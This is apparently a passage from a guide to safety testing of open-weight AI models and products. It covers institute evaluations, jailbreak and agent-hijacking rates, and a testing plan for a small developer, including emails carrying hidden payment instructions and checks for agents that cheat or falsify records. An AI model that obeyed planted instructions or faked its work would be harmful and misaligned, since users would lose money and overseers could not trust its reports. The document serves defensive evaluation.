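A developer can also try to avoid teaching a model to hack. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. It also measured how well the model could write working attacks and published an account of this. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the account unusually frank for a product launch.

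UK AISI later found that this approach has limits, as the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks even after the cuts. General programming skill is probably enough for much of the work in such attacks. The cuts may still have helped, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how well the model would have done without them.

Moonshot made the model available on its own servers in late October and published the weights on 4 November. Until then, it could still have decided not to publish them. A developer could plan such a period deliberately, extend it to a month, and invite outsiders to test the model and retrain copies on its servers. If they found a serious problem, the developer would keep the weights private.

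#### Models that nobody submitted

Some developers never ask for an outside test. Institutes can then download the weights after release and run the model on their own machines, without the developer's permission or any request limits.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions as agents built on the American models.

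CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to succeed, so there is reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Its joint work with UK AISI on Kimi K3 is stronger in this respect. It also came earlier. The findings were published on 23 July, and Moonshot had said it would release the weights at the end of the month, so the institutes must have tested the model through Moonshot's own service.

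Testing after release can't undo the release, but it helps companies choose a model and helps defenders anticipate attacks. It can also correct false alarms, such as when a developer's launch claims make a model sound more dangerous than it is.

#### Joint exercises between countries

The international network of government AI institutes has used less-capable models to improve its methods. In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. A larger group then tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Open-weight models suit joint exercises because every institute can run an identical copy without negotiating access.

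A third exercise in 2025 tested agents. In one part, testers gave two agents a set of tools and tasks in eight languages. They judged everything each agent did, including its reasoning, its use of tools and its final answer. If an agent carried out even part of a malicious task, they counted it as a failure. Two AI models and human reviewers marked the results.

A small developer can copy most of this. If it sells a product in Malay and French, it should test in both, because refusals trained mainly in English may be weaker in other languages. Someone who speaks each language should check some of the automated grades.

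### Testing the product

A company that builds on someone else's model has to test the finished product itself, with its own documents, instructions and tools.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation ran in 2025, tried a practical arrangement. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI, including a hospital and a bank, with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair chose the risks that mattered for one real product and designed tests for them. Four lessons came out of the work:

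- **Test what matters in this setting.** General benchmarks say little about whether a summary of a patient's record leaves out an allergy. The people who do the job have to help define a serious mistake.
- **Expect to create test data.** Few organisations had suitable examples ready, particularly of rare or hostile cases.
- **Look inside the product.** If an assistant gives a wrong answer about company policy, it may have found the wrong document or misread the right one. Testers can separate these faults by checking each step.
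- **Use AI models as markers with care.** They make large tests affordable, but people must check them against their own judgement.

The pairs worked on products with fairly well-defined uses, so the pilot provides less evidence about agents that choose their own tools. The participants had also volunteered, and a company that doesn't want to know its product's faults would be harder to work with.

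Hijacking deserves special attention when the underlying model is open-weight. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on Gray Swan's results, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon.

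A quick test can easily miss this vulnerability. If the 15 attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro were independent and equally effective, each would succeed about 7% of the time (1 − 0.353^(1/15) ≈ 0.067). If a company tried only three of them, there would be about an 81% chance that all three would fail (0.933³ ≈ 0.81), and the company might wrongly conclude that the model was secure.

Kolter argues that companies hosting an open-weight model themselves should care most about how it behaves by default. This is right, because these companies have no provider monitoring the model for problems.

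### A minimum programme for a small developer

Suppose a company with 12 employees adapts an open-weight model to read suppliers' emails, match invoices and prepare payments. It will run the product on its own servers and may publish the weights later. Two employees have two weeks for testing.

#### What to reuse

The employees start with published test results for the original model from its developer, government institutes and firms such as Gray Swan. They check that each result is for the exact version they use. They can reuse most results on biology and hacking, since training on invoices shouldn't add such knowledge. But they can't rely on earlier results for refusals, cheating and hijacking, because even harmless further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

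#### What to test afresh

**Dangerous skills.** The employees give the original and the adapted model the same 200 public questions on hacking and 200 on biology. With samples of this size, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points between the two models' scores may be due to chance.

To test for hijacking, the testers write 20 emails with hidden instructions, such as a request to change a supplier's bank details, and place each in 15 different conversations. If none of the 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, but someone has to approve every payment anyway.

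To test for cheating, the testers set the agent 25 ordinary jobs and ran each one five times. A few of the jobs were impossible, such as matching an invoice to an order that doesn't exist. The agent should report the problem rather than invent an order.

The company can use a second AI model as a monitor to search the records for cheating, as UK AISI does. AISI checked its monitor against examples that people had identified, but still treats its figures for cheating as minimums. The employees can run a similar, smaller check by planting ten faked examples of cheating in the records. If the monitor finds eight, they can assume that it also misses about a fifth of the real ones.

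Clear instructions are also worth trying, though the company has to test them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. A strict warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, so the results for individual models are rough.

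**Open weights.** Before publishing the weights, the employees train a copy of the model on a few hundred harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then ask it the questions on dangerous skills again. They should do this on an isolated machine and delete the copy afterwards. This test is far weaker than OpenAI's study, but it shows what an unskilled attacker would get.

#### When to call in a security firm

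A firm is worth its fee when a successful attack could move money, expose private data or run commands. A successful attack on this product could do the first two. At $300 an hour, 40 hours of attacks cost $12,000. If two weeks of work by two employees costs another $12,000 and computing costs a few hundred dollars, the programme costs less than a tenth of the cheapest audit.

If the product only suggested categories for invoices, the company could skip the firm and rely on its own tests.

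#### What should trigger fuller testing

The company writes down its limits before it sees any results:

| Result | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The adapted model beats the original by more than 10 points on hacking or biology | Repeats the test with more questions, and asks a specialist to examine the model if the gain is real |
| With its refusals removed, the model matches the best downloadable model in a dangerous skill | Keeps the weights private and arranges a full outside test |
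| A planted email changes bank details or reveals another customer's data | Removes the permission, repairs the fault, and has the firm attack the repaired version |
| The agent falsifies a record or hides a failure, even once | Searches for the same fault in similar jobs, and delays release until a person checks every record |
| An institute reports a serious new weakness in the original model | Repeats the relevant test within days |
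| The product gets a new tool or wider access | Repeats the hijacking and cheating tests |

The thresholds are judgements, and another company could reasonably choose different ones. A limit on dangerous skills should also account for the fact that a small team will rarely elicit a model's full abilities.

Companies that use the same original model could split the cost of auditing it, which is the expensive part of testing. If ten of them shared a $300,000 audit, each would pay $30,000 for a far more thorough examination than it could afford alone. Each would still have to test its own tools, data and instructions, which the audit wouldn't cover.
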